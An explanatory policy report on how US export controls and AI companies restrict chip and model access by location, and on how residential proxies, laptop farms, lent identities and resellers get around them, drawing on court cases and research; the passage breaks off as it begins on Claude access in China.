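# Location controls on AI chips and model access, and how well they withstand proxies

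## What location controls check and who gets around them

Location controls are rules and technical checks that allow or refuse access to computer chips, computing services and AI models based on where they are used or who is ultimately buying or using them. The United States applies them to the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, and American AI companies apply them to their own models. China is the main target of both. Users in barred countries often get past the controls through a local intermediary, meaning a person, device or company in a permitted place that acts for someone who is barred. Examples include a household that relays internet traffic, a person who looks after a laptop, and a firm that buys servers in its own name.

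### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone who wants to send a controlled product to a restricted buyer needs an export licence from BIS for that transaction. The chip controls date from October 2022, and BIS has widened them in steps since then. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls are meant to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier AI models, which have military as well as civilian uses.

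BIS reviews some license applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. In January 2026, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, that it would review applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case when the buyer is in China or Macau. The same rule kept the presumption of denial for buyers elsewhere whose parent company is headquartered in China. A Shanghai firm's subsidiary in a third country therefore faces a stricter review for an H200 than the firm itself does.

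Enforcement is harder than licensing. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that BIS looks for violations in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, which are visits abroad to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

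### Three places for a control

A control can sit at the model's interface, the rented computer or the chip itself, and the controller can observe different things at each.

People send requests to a model through its interface, which is a website or programming connection. The company that owns the model runs the location control at this point, and government has little part in it. A January 2025 rule created an export classification for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but BIS removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster noted. Refusing service to users who appear to be in certain places is called geofencing. Companies usually do this with IP geolocation, which means guessing where a user is from the internet address the traffic comes from.

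A service can only guess a visitor's country from an internet address, because addresses belong to networks, not places. It looks up the address in a commercial database, which divides addresses into blocks, called prefixes, and gives each block a location based partly on what network operators publish about their own addresses. The method has problems well beyond AI. *Where are you?*, published by APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives the example of an Australian law that requires social media operators to know whether a user is in Australia, although many devices have no satellite positioning to consult. In December 2025 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards, held a three-day workshop on the problems and possible replacements. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood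 and Pauly, 2026) records the workshop.

Even a perfect database would locate only the point where traffic emerges onto the open internet. A virtual private network (VPN) carries the user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, so the website receives that server's address instead of the user's.

When computing power is rented, the data centre or cloud company enforces location controls, relying mostly on paperwork. A developer that cannot import chips can lease time on them in another country, which Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe as a path of least resistance for restricted firms. The standard safeguard is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires the provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The January 2026 licences for China include a KYC duty. If the chip buyer is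 a data centre that rents out its machines, it must vet its own customers and keep prohibited parties from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A provider that rents out chips has an advantage over one that sells them because it already meters usage for billing, as Tang and Tran point out, and can in principle cut a customer off at once.

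Export licensing now also covers some chips rented out by data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. BIS (2026) justified the requirement by saying that remote access through data centres in third countries could otherwise defeat the limits on shipping the chips.

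The last place to check location is the chip itself. In the system that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends, trusted computers at known locations send the chip a message and time the reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Tang and Tran put the precision of early versions at a few hundred miles. The method also works only if the chip is plugged in. Avellar (2026) cautions in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where a smuggler might well prefer to divert them.

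Avellar separates three things that a government may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it and what for. The distinction matters because American rules have never been purely about geography. They depend on where the customer and its parent company are headquartered. That test predates the November 2026 rule, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), in a note on earlier BIS guidance, traced it to before January 2025. Neither an internet address nor a chip's reply, however precisely timed, can show which company owns the customer.

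### How an intermediary fills the gap

An Nvidia chip lawfully held by a company in Singapore might, in an example from Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, be running regional cloud services for an American firm, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its reply to a timing check would be the same in both cases. If the company has a client in Shenzhen and needs to rent more capacity from a neighbour, it can produce genuine Singaporean registration papers. If its staff put the client's questions to an American AI model, the model's owner sees a Singaporean address. All these checks give accurate information, but only about the intermediary.

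The example shows that knowing where a chip is differs from knowing who is using it. Tech Policy Press uses it to argue against tracking chips at all, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because a location check could catch the company if it shipped the rack to Shenzhen.

Intermediaries differ in what they lend, and a check that exposes one kind of loan may be useless against another.

A residential proxy relays traffic through a household's internet connection, so that the traffic seems to start there. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) reports a small test of such proxies. The researchers sent requests to their own web server through BrightData, a commercial proxy service whose relays sit on ordinary people's devices, and looked up the arriving addresses in a geolocation database. The country and network both matched what BrightData had promised for 2,314 requests.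 Five others did not match, and only three of those had the wrong country. The test is imperfect proof of where the relays physically were, since databases make mistakes, but it is close to the right test for judging whether proxies can get past a geofence, which consults the same sort of database.

A lent device gives the controller more to check, but all its location information is accurate. In a laptop farm, a helper keeps computers in a home or office, and people abroad operate them remotely. The computers and their internet connections really are in the permitted country, and a satellite fix would show the same. Location checks would therefore miss the arrangement, though a check on how the computers are used might detect the remote control.

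An identity is a name and the evidence used to verify it, such as a passport, phone number or bank card. Someone using another person's identity can get an account past the checks a service makes on individuals. The owner may have lent the identity, sold it or had it stolen, and the service receives the same documents in each case.

Lending a company is the most powerful of these arrangements, because a working company has its own addresses, devices and identities. It can sign leases, import servers and pass KYC checks as itself. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to map routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including shipment through Southeast Asia. It also examines the ownership structure behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. Avellar recommends software that searches company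 filings for hidden links to restricted parties, but warns that it works for screening before a sale, not for monitoring afterwards. The software would also find no ownership link if the intermediary is an independent local business with a Chinese client. On paper, the November 2026 rule covers that case, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. But the exporter's duty depends on what it knows, and intermediaries are used largely to hide the client.

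### Three degrees of resistance

Withstanding intermediaries can mean any of three things. A control may prevent evasion, so that the barred user fails even with a willing intermediary. It may detect evasion, perhaps months later. Or it may only make evasion harder, because intermediaries want to be paid, detours take time, and more people have to risk prosecution.

How well a location control works depends on how someone gets access to the chip as well as on the control itself. A timing check nearly prevents a chip in Beijing from being passed off as one in Singapore, because no signal travels faster than light and the Beijing chip cannot respond to a computer in Singapore as quickly as a chip there would. The check does not stop a Chinese engineer from logging in to a chip that never left Singapore.

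Few specialists expect complete prevention. Feldgoise called it impossible in the interview with Tavenner and said the goal is to find and break up large smuggling rings. He expects location checks on chips to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, though he added that nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. Avellar likewise argues that a check can be worthwhile even if it can be evaded.

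Detecting a violation matters only if someone acts on it, and Avellar describes BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. Added expense matters only if there is no cheaper route. Tang and Tran warn that tighter rules on renting could push buyers back towards smuggled hardware, just as tighter rules on hardware made renting attractive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", so governments should use layers of controls. That seems right, but layers help most when they examine different things, and three checks that all stop at the same Singaporean company are little better than one.

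Making evasion harder can still be valuable in a race because it can delay competitors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Its rival Z.AI released a flagship model late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both companies are still building models.

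### Why false alarms count

Any check strict enough to catch intermediaries will also stop some lawful users. Because lawful users far outnumber barred ones, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. For example, a service might have 100,000 users, of whom 100 are barred. If its check catches 90 of the barred users and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, 999 of its 1,089 alarms will be about lawful users. The service must then either investigate every alarm or refuse about a thousand lawful customers to exclude 90 barred ones.

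Geolocation databases are less accurate for some users than for others. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) compared four large databases with known locations in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed lines and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks. Failure rates were 9 to 20 percent in Europe, 53 to 61 percent in Asia and 66 to 72 percent in Africa. Nabi and colleagues attribute much of this to coarse prefixes, the blocks of addresses to which a database gives a single location. About 70 percent of the mobile blocks cover an area more than 100 kilometres across. An error of 200 kilometres often still places a user in the right country, so these figures do not measure how often users are wrongly refused. But they suggest that those most at risk of this are people on phones, people near borders and people in the regions where the databases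 are weakest.

Location checks on chips can also fail near borders, because a margin of error of a few hundred miles may be too wide to show which side a data centre is on. Regulators will harass lawful operators if they treat every doubtful case as a violation, and will miss diverted chips if they let all of them pass.

One drawback of controls on rented computing is the loss of privacy. Customers can avoid a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power by splitting a large job into small ones. Members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a sensitive job could run on about ten separate clusters, the monitoring threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies might then have to compare payment details, log-in times and patterns of work across many accounts, most of them belonging to university researchers, start-ups and ordinary firms.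 Other members thought that a well-chosen threshold would still be far above routine use. If it isn't, some of these researchers and firms could rent from a provider outside the United States, where American controls may be less effective.

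## Residential proxies and the limits of checking internet addresses

The database behind a geofence usually lists the network that holds an address as well as the country, and the network's name is often more useful. Commercial VPN companies mostly run their servers in data centres, so their addresses belong to hosting companies. Few people browse the web from a data centre, so a service can refuse all of a hosting company's addresses and block few ordinary users. It can also subscribe to each popular VPN and record the addresses that the traffic comes from. The locations that VPN companies advertise are less reliable. In *CalcuLatency*, Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024) found six VPN addresses, supposedly in Mexico, Chile and other Latin American countries, that replied to a server in the American Midwest too quickly to be in those countries.

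A service can learn much less from a household's address. It belongs to an internet provider that has assigned the neighbouring addresses to other homes, and the database correctly lists it as a home connection in a permitted country. Blocking the address blocks the household, and because providers reassign addresses, a different household may have it next month. On mobile networks, thousands of phones can share one address, as Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* points out, so a single block can shut out all of them.

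Residential proxy companies rent out home internet addresses. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RTT*, studied how this works in EarnApp, an app through which BrightData enrols people's devices. The app keeps a connection open to a gateway server that BrightData controls. A customer's request for a web page goes to the gateway, then to a phone or computer in somebody's home, which opens its own connection to the website. The page comes back the same way. The data is encrypted all the way between the customer and the website, so the home device cannot read what it passes on.

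### 911 S5

Residential proxy services need many home internet connections, and some have used them without the owners' consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes the case against YunHe Wang, a Chinese national arrested in May 2024. Prosecutors allege that Wang built a proxy service called 911 S5 by spreading malicious software from 2014 to July 2022. They say he spread some of it through VPN programs such as MaskVPN and DewVPN, so people who installed these programs to hide their internet addresses were letting strangers use them. He also allegedly used distributors who bundled the malware with other files, including pirated software.

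The department counted more than 19 million addresses over the life of the service, including 613,841 (about 3 percent) in the United States. The total is a poor measure of how many relays a customer could choose from at any moment, since one computer can have many addresses over eight years. Krebs on Security (2022) put the supply at hundreds of thousands of Windows computers a day. Some were business machines, according to the indictment in *United States v. Wang*.

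Customers paid Wang about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022, according to the department. The government traced an estimated 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, with losses above $5.9 billion, to addresses in the network. Other customers used stolen credit cards to buy American goods and export them illegally, and BIS joined the investigation.

One group placed about 2,525 fraudulent orders, worth $5.5 million, with an online shop for the US military. Card-fraud systems and investigators stopped most of the purchases, which limited the loss to about $254,000. The group's internet addresses would have passed a geofence, but investigators could also check the payments.

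911 S5 had already shut down once before the arrest, in July 2022, after a data breach destroyed key parts of its business, as Krebs on Security reported at the time. Spur's *CloudRouter* describes its return under a new name. The 2024 operation targeted both versions. Officers seized 23 domains, more than 70 servers and assets worth about $30 million, and the Treasury sanctioned Wang and two other people. The department said it had ended the attempt to rebuild the service.

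### IPIDEA

The Chinese company IPIDEA recruited devices mainly through other companies' apps. It paid developers for each download of a game or utility that included its software kit. These apps worked as advertised, but they also turned the user's phone or computer into a relay. Google found the code in as many as 600 Android apps, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google also found 3,075 Windows programs that contacted IPIDEA's control servers, some of them disguised as Windows Update, though IPIDEA had not distributed these directly.

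Other apps offered people "easy cash" for their unused bandwidth, so some households had agreed to take part, though they may not have understood what that involved.

IPIDEA advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, with 69,000 new ones each day. These are the seller's own figures, but if the daily one is even roughly right, the network added about two million addresses a month, and any blocklist would soon be out of date. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* quotes Google's statement that it saw more than 550 hacking and espionage groups sending traffic through IPIDEA's relays in one week of January 2026.

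That month, Google took legal action to remove dozens of domains through which IPIDEA sold access and controlled devices, and it set Android's built-in security system to remove the affected apps from certified devices. Dubois reported in *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* that the Wall Street Journal expected IPIDEA's network to lose about nine million devices. That is more than the number of addresses IPIDEA had advertised, which shows how rough all these counts are.

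IPIDEA survived by buying from its rivals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that operators who lose their own devices resell other companies' capacity, so a network can appear to recover. Customers also moved to a competitor, NetNut. In Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026), Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxies, says that NetNut became much more popular after the action against IPIDEA and matched it in size, quality and price.

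In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, and Google cut off the accounts NetNut used to control devices. Google estimated that the network included at least two million devices. It expects the effects to spread further this time because many other brands resold NetNut's relays, but it also describes the industry as rapidly expanding.

Takedowns like these depend on evidence of malware, deception or crime, so they do not affect companies whose relays are in homes that knowingly agreed to share a connection. A relay has the same effect on a geofence whether or not the household consented, and these companies can be very large. Ali and colleagues report that BrightData has more than 72 million addresses in 195 countries.

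### What an address costs

In 2022 PIA S5 Proxy, an IPIDEA brand, charged $36 for 150 addresses, or 24 cents each, according to a price table in *A Closer Exploration of Residential Proxies and CAPTCHA Breaking Services*. The TrendAI paper calls the brand the successor to 911. Most of the other companies in the table charged roughly $4 to $14 a gigabyte. Prices do not seem to have risen much since. Plisio's guide, a vendor's publication and not strong evidence, lists mobile proxies at $10 to $30 a gigabyte in 2026, about three times the residential price.

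The relayed connections that Ali and colleagues recorded carried 63 kilobytes on average, so even at $14 a gigabyte each would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. Someone copying a video library would notice the bill, but someone in a barred country exchanging text with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would hardly notice it and has more trouble finding an acceptable phone number or bank card. Takedowns also do not seem to have made access scarce, if IPIDEA's customers could move to NetNut at about the same price.

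### Detecting a relay by its delays

Because the address is genuine, services need another way to detect residential proxies, and researchers have mostly used timing. A connection to a website normally opens with a TCP handshake, a short exchange in which two machines confirm that they can reach each other. With a residential proxy, the device in the home completes the handshake itself, so the handshake is as quick as it would be for the household's own traffic. The encrypted session that follows runs to the customer's machine, so any message that machine must answer has to travel from the home to the gateway, then to the customer, and back again. These answers therefore arrive more slowly than the handshake, whereas on a direct connection the two take about equally long. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) notes that the difference is often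 large enough to identify residential proxy traffic.

A VPN requires a different comparison. It passes the handshake through to the user's own machine, so the handshake is as slow as everything after it. CalcuLatency, the system that Ramesh and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, handles both cases by combining four timings:

- The server sends the visitor's browser 100 small messages and keeps the fastest reply. Only the browser can answer these, wherever it is.
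- It times the TCP handshake.
- It sends five pings, which are test messages to the visible address. If there is a relay, the relay answers.
- It sends packets that expire at successive routers on the way to the visible address, and times the response from the farthest one it can reach.

The last timing is there because most home connections ignore pings. When the researchers pinged a million random addresses, only about one in ten replied.

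The system then subtracts the network's delay from the browser's. In the paper's example, a user in India connects to a server in the United States through a VPN server in Canada. The browser in India takes 250 milliseconds to answer and the VPN server takes 35, a gap of 215. Ramesh and colleagues treat a gap over 50 milliseconds as a sign of a distant relay. A user cannot cheat by answering late, since that widens the gap. Answering early doesn't work either, because the reply must repeat a random number contained in each message.

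The researchers tested the system on 1,174 connections, most from their own devices and the rest from volunteers. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 210 direct connections (0.95 percent) and correctly flagged 828 of the 964 that came through a VPN or proxy (86 percent). The detection rate was 89 percent in the researchers' own tests and 64 percent among the volunteers, many of whom were using a VPN server close to home.

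The paper reports that the system missed only 2.9 percent of relays, but that figure excludes relays within 650 miles of the user, servers with false advertised locations, and one mislabelled test. Excluding nearby relays is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which was to stop people from faking a distant location to earn more from online advertising. It is too generous for a location control aimed at China, because Seoul is within 650 miles of both Beijing and Shanghai, and Taipei is even closer to Shanghai. Cables do not run in straight lines, so a relay in Seoul might well produce a gap of more than 50 milliseconds, but a service could not count on it.

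CalcuLatency's tests used commercial VPNs and the researchers' own proxies, not residential networks. Ali and colleagues studied residential proxies by running EarnApp on emulated Android phones for 15 months, recording more than 110,000 relayed connections. They then trained a classifier to tell relayed connections from direct ones, as a website would have to, using little more than the timing and size of the first 20 packets. In a test with 328 relayed connections and 2,000 direct ones, it caught 98 percent of the relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the direct ones.

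Even so, relayed connections are hard to detect without false alarms when they are rare. When Ali and colleagues mixed 10 relayed connections with 2,000 direct ones, the classifier found all 10, but 4 of its 14 alarms were false. At the same error rates, a service with 100 relayed users among 100,000 would get about 98 correct alarms and 200 false ones. There would probably be more false alarms in practice, because the study's direct connections came from a script browsing 100 websites in a single test set-up, whereas real households have crowded Wi-Fi and weak mobile signals.

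A correct alert may also involve a legitimate user. CalcuLatency flagged one volunteer who had reported a direct connection, and the researchers concluded that the person had left Apple's iCloud Private Relay on. Ramesh and colleagues advise against using delay as the only evidence of abuse, since many people use VPNs for privacy.

### When the delay test fails

The check's weakness at short distances is the easiest for users to exploit without knowing it, because they only have to pick a nearby relay. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) notes that the gap between the two measurements can also vanish when the proxy software runs on the user's own machine, because both measurements then end in the same place.

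Proxy companies could also disguise their timing. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues, this cut an earlier detector's success rate at catching relayed connections from 99 percent to 8 percent. Nobody had yet observed proxy companies doing anything so sophisticated, which Ali and colleagues attribute to internet providers not trying hard to detect them. That could change if AI companies and others began refusing relayed traffic on a large scale. The 98 percent detection rate for websites may then fall, since that classifier also relies mainly on timing and the researchers did not test it against disguised timing.

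A household's internet provider is much better placed to detect relaying than the website is. It carries the home's traffic with both the gateway and the website, so it can check whether the two rise and fall together. With this extra information, the best model that Ali and colleagues built detected 86 percent of relayed connections despite the disguised timing. But an AI company has no access to that traffic. It would need providers in every permitted country to monitor their customers' connections and share the results, which is a lot of surveillance to enforce a location restriction.

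A delay test also cannot detect someone abroad who remotely controls a computer in the permitted country. The browser runs on that computer, which completes the handshake and answers every later message, so the two delays match.

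## North Korean laptop farms and the limits of checking devices and identities

North Korea has used this kind of remote control for years to place its programmers in jobs at American companies. A UN resolution requires countries to send home most North Koreans who earn money on their territory, and a company that hires one may be breaking American law. The programmers therefore pose as Americans who work from home. Many live in China, Russia or Southeast Asia, according to the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The US Treasury estimated that the schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the government keeps 85 to 90 percent of the revenue.

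### The Chapman case

Companies usually send a remote employee a laptop set up to reach their internal network. Between October 2020 and October 2023, Christina Chapman received such laptops at her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. The supposed employees were people abroad who had applied under the names of real Americans, often through staffing agencies, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*.

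The helper at such a farm logs each laptop on to the employer's network, and a worker abroad then takes it over through remote-access software, according to *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) by the IRS, the US tax agency, which helped investigate.

Chapman kept notes showing which company and identity went with each machine. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

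The scheme deceived 309 American companies and two foreign ones, including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker. The workers used 68 stolen identities, so each was used at four or five companies on average over the three years. They received more than $17.1 million in pay. Much of it appeared on the tax records of the people whose names they were using, leaving more than 70 Americans with false tax liabilities. One victim could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using the same Social Security number, according to a prosecutors' memo reported by Fortune (2025).

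Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She also had to forfeit about $284,000 meant for the North Koreans and pay a judgment of $176,850, which Fortune reported was the amount she had charged for her help. The judgment equals about 1 percent of what the workers earned.

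### What the employers' checks established

The delivery address was a real American house, but the supposed employee didn't live there. In July, the FBI (2025) advised companies to ship equipment only to the address on a new hire's identity documents, and to ask for more proof if the person wants it sent elsewhere. Holland & Knight also list a change of shipping address soon after hiring as a warning sign. Checking that the addresses match takes little effort and might have worked well against Chapman, since dozens of unrelated people would have needed documents showing her address, though they could have used forged ones.

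The laptop was the company's own machine, and a location check would have correctly placed it in Arizona. Such a check could have exposed only the 49 devices sent abroad, and only if their users did not hide their location with a VPN or proxy.

The workers posed as real Americans using false documents, some of which reached the Department of Homeland Security. Looking up a stolen name in a government database may not expose the fraud, because the name belongs to a real person who is allowed to work, and the database doesn't record who typed it in.

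In a video interview, the employer may see an accomplice instead of the North Korean worker. Holland & Knight describe accomplices who appear on camera, blame technical problems and move the substantive questions to a phone call or chat, where the worker answers them. Other workers alter their own appearance with deepfake video. A separate North Korean operation, which steals cryptocurrency, uses recordings instead of live accomplices. According to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), the hackers play old webcam footage of people their target knows, then fake a technical fault before the target expects much conversation. Requiring spoken answers on camera would probably defeat both the recordings and the accomplices who leave the answers to someone else, though a paid stand-in who knows the subject would still pass.

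Chapman received workers' wages by direct deposit into her own accounts and forged payroll cheques made out to the stolen identities. Japan's Ministry of Finance lists a mismatch between the name on an account and the name of its payee as a warning sign. An employer would see at most one such mismatch, whereas Chapman's bank could see many people's wages reaching one customer.

### How many farms there are and what gives them away

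In June 2025 the FBI searched 21 known or suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops. The Justice Department announced a total of 29 searches that month, apparently including eight from October 2024. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 laptops and other devices.

Indictments and other charges announced in January 2025, June 2025 and October 2026 named or counted 33 defendants, many of whom are out of prosecutors' reach. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reported that 10 of the 14 defendants in the October 2026 case were in China and two, both Americans, were under arrest. Most of the people who go to prison are therefore the helpers. American courts had sentenced eight of them in the five months to May 2026, according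 to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

Prison sentences in these cases vary widely. Kejia Wang, who managed a group of helpers from New Jersey, was sentenced to 108 months, and Matthew Knoot of Nashville to 18. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to workers at 40 American companies, was sentenced to 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

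Officials have said less about how they find the farms. When they announced Chapman's charges, plea and sentence, they did not explain what first led them to her house or mention an informant. The evidence they have published shows what they found after an investigation began, which may differ from what prompted it.

Some of that evidence linked one farm to another. Didenko's operation had at least three American laptop farms, and one of his customers asked him to send a laptop from one of those farms to Chapman's farm. Messages and shipping records like these can lead investigators from one search to searches of other farms.

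Bank records also connect the people involved. Wang and another helper, Zhenxing Wang, set up companies with websites and bank accounts but no employees or business, to make the workers appear to belong to legitimate firms. The accounts took in millions of dollars from employers, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. When the government seized 29 accounts in June 2025, most of the money was already gone, and only tens of thousands of dollars remained.

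Employers can also look for signs that someone is controlling a laptop remotely. Remote-access software leaves traces on the laptop, and a company can forbid programs it hasn't approved. The Wangs' group avoided the need for such software by using a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch, which connects to the laptop's ports and lets someone elsewhere see the screen and type. An employer can still check which devices the laptop detects, but since May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike has seen the workers disguise this equipment, for example by making a video capture card appear to the laptop as a webcam. Otto reports that they also reused the same disguised device in several jobs, which gives investigators a way to link them.

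The FBI says the workers have responded to raids by using more farms with fewer laptops at each. The seizures support this only roughly, because they come from different investigations and some of the suspected farms may not have been farms. Chapman had more than 90 laptops in one house in 2023. The searches of October 2024 found about nine per location, those of June 2025 between six and seven, and those of September 2026 fewer than five. A home with four laptops looks much more like an ordinary household than Chapman's did, and the workers lose less if it is raided.

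None of these methods caught the schemes quickly. Chapman's ran for three years, the Wangs' for about as long, and the one behind the October 2026 indictment for six years. CrowdStrike expects the Texas raids to have a limited, mostly local effect, though its executive Adam Meyers told Otto that every seized laptop raises North Korea's costs.

### Making a person appear

A laptop and a set of papers can both pass inspection without the employee being present, so the FBI recommended in 2025 that employers require in-person drug tests or fingerprinting where possible. In its July 2026 alert, Japan's Ministry of Finance likewise urged online job platforms to require in-person interviews.

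An in-person check works best against a stolen identity, because the real owner doesn't know about the scheme and won't attend. The worker must find someone who resembles the photograph or forge a document to match whoever goes. The check is much weaker when the owner has lent the identity, because the owner can attend. Three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 had given overseas workers their own names and kept the laptops in their homes. Two of them, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, who was a serving soldier, also took drug tests for the workers, according to the Justice Department. Their involvement ended in 2022, so the workers had a way around in-person checks years before the FBI recommended them.

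The practice has since spread. In October 2026 the FBI warned that North Korean workers were paying Americans to attend interviews, give urine samples and submit fingerprints in their place. The workers look for people with money troubles, who are less likely to ask questions. Some also subcontract the job itself to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, which puts another person between the employer and North Korea.

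A single appearance shows only that someone was willing to show up, and someone else can do the job afterwards. The FBI therefore suggests keeping images from the interview to compare with the person in later meetings, and now recommends repeated identity checks throughout employment, combined with evidence from devices and payments. A stand-in would then have to stay available for months, which is more expensive and riskier than one visit to a clinic.

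Applications can fail even when they use a real person's identity and excellent credentials. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a defence contractor let others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs in 2025, and few of the applications succeeded. The Arizona broadcaster AZPM reported that attempts in the Chapman case to get jobs at Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service also failed. Stricter government vetting may explain this, though officials did not identify the check that stopped the attempts.

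Stand-ins have been cheap to hire. Salazar earned at least $4,500 over about three years, and Travis at least $51,397. The three Georgia men together received under 5 percent of the $1.28 million that employers paid, and the Wangs' group received about 14 percent of its scheme's revenue. Workers could pay helpers much more and still profit, so the threat of prison probably affects the supply of helpers more than pay does.

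The FBI has not estimated what in-person checks would cost employers, but the Wang case gives some idea of what they would be worth. The scheme cost more than 100 companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage, or roughly $30,000 each. If one remote hire in 1,000 were a North Korean worker and checks caught all of them, an employer would save about $30 per hire, which might cover a visit to a local clinic but not a flight to head office. The saving would be about $300 per hire if the rate were one in 100.

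These schemes also harm others besides employers. In the Wang case, someone overseas copied export-controlled military data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The government has more reason than most employers to want strict checks, but the FBI itself warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false alarms, which could hurt legitimate employees and exclude qualified candidates. Blocking names known from earlier schemes can also shut out the people whose identities the workers stole.

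### What carries over to AI

A laptop farm's devices are physically in a permitted country, so they can get a barred user past an AI model's location checks as easily as past an employer's. Americans have also bought and funded AI models for North Korean workers, according to the FBI's 2025 notice.

An AI company is in a weaker position than an employer for two reasons. First, an employer owns the laptop, so it can ban remote-access software and examine what is plugged in, whereas an AI company has no such rights over a customer's computer. Second, an employer pays the worker, and investigators can follow the wages abroad, while an AI company receives payment from a local customer and cannot see any money that a barred user gives that customer.

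The largest difference is scale. A company laptop serves one worker at a time, and each new job requires another laptop, another round of hiring and more of the helper's attention. Software can relay requests from thousands of people through one AI account or rented server, so a single willing intermediary may be enough for all of them. The intermediary's fee and risk of prosecution are then spread over many users. But heavy sharing leaves signs, such as activity at all hours. Closing one account also cuts off everyone who depends on it until the intermediary opens another.

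An employer that will pay someone tens of thousands of dollars can afford to meet that person several times, but a company selling cheap subscriptions to millions of strangers would find even one meeting with each of them too expensive.

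## Claude in China and the resale of blocked model access

Anthropic sells subscriptions of this kind and tries harder than OpenAI to keep people in China from getting them. Its safeguards have often failed, mostly because people there use Claude through resellers in permitted countries.

### Who may use Claude

When Anthropic opened Claude to the public in July 2023, it accepted users only in the United States and Britain. *Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, recounts that the company has since added many countries to its list but never mainland China. Anthropic backs this list with checks at registration. A new customer needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a billing address that matches the card, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026).

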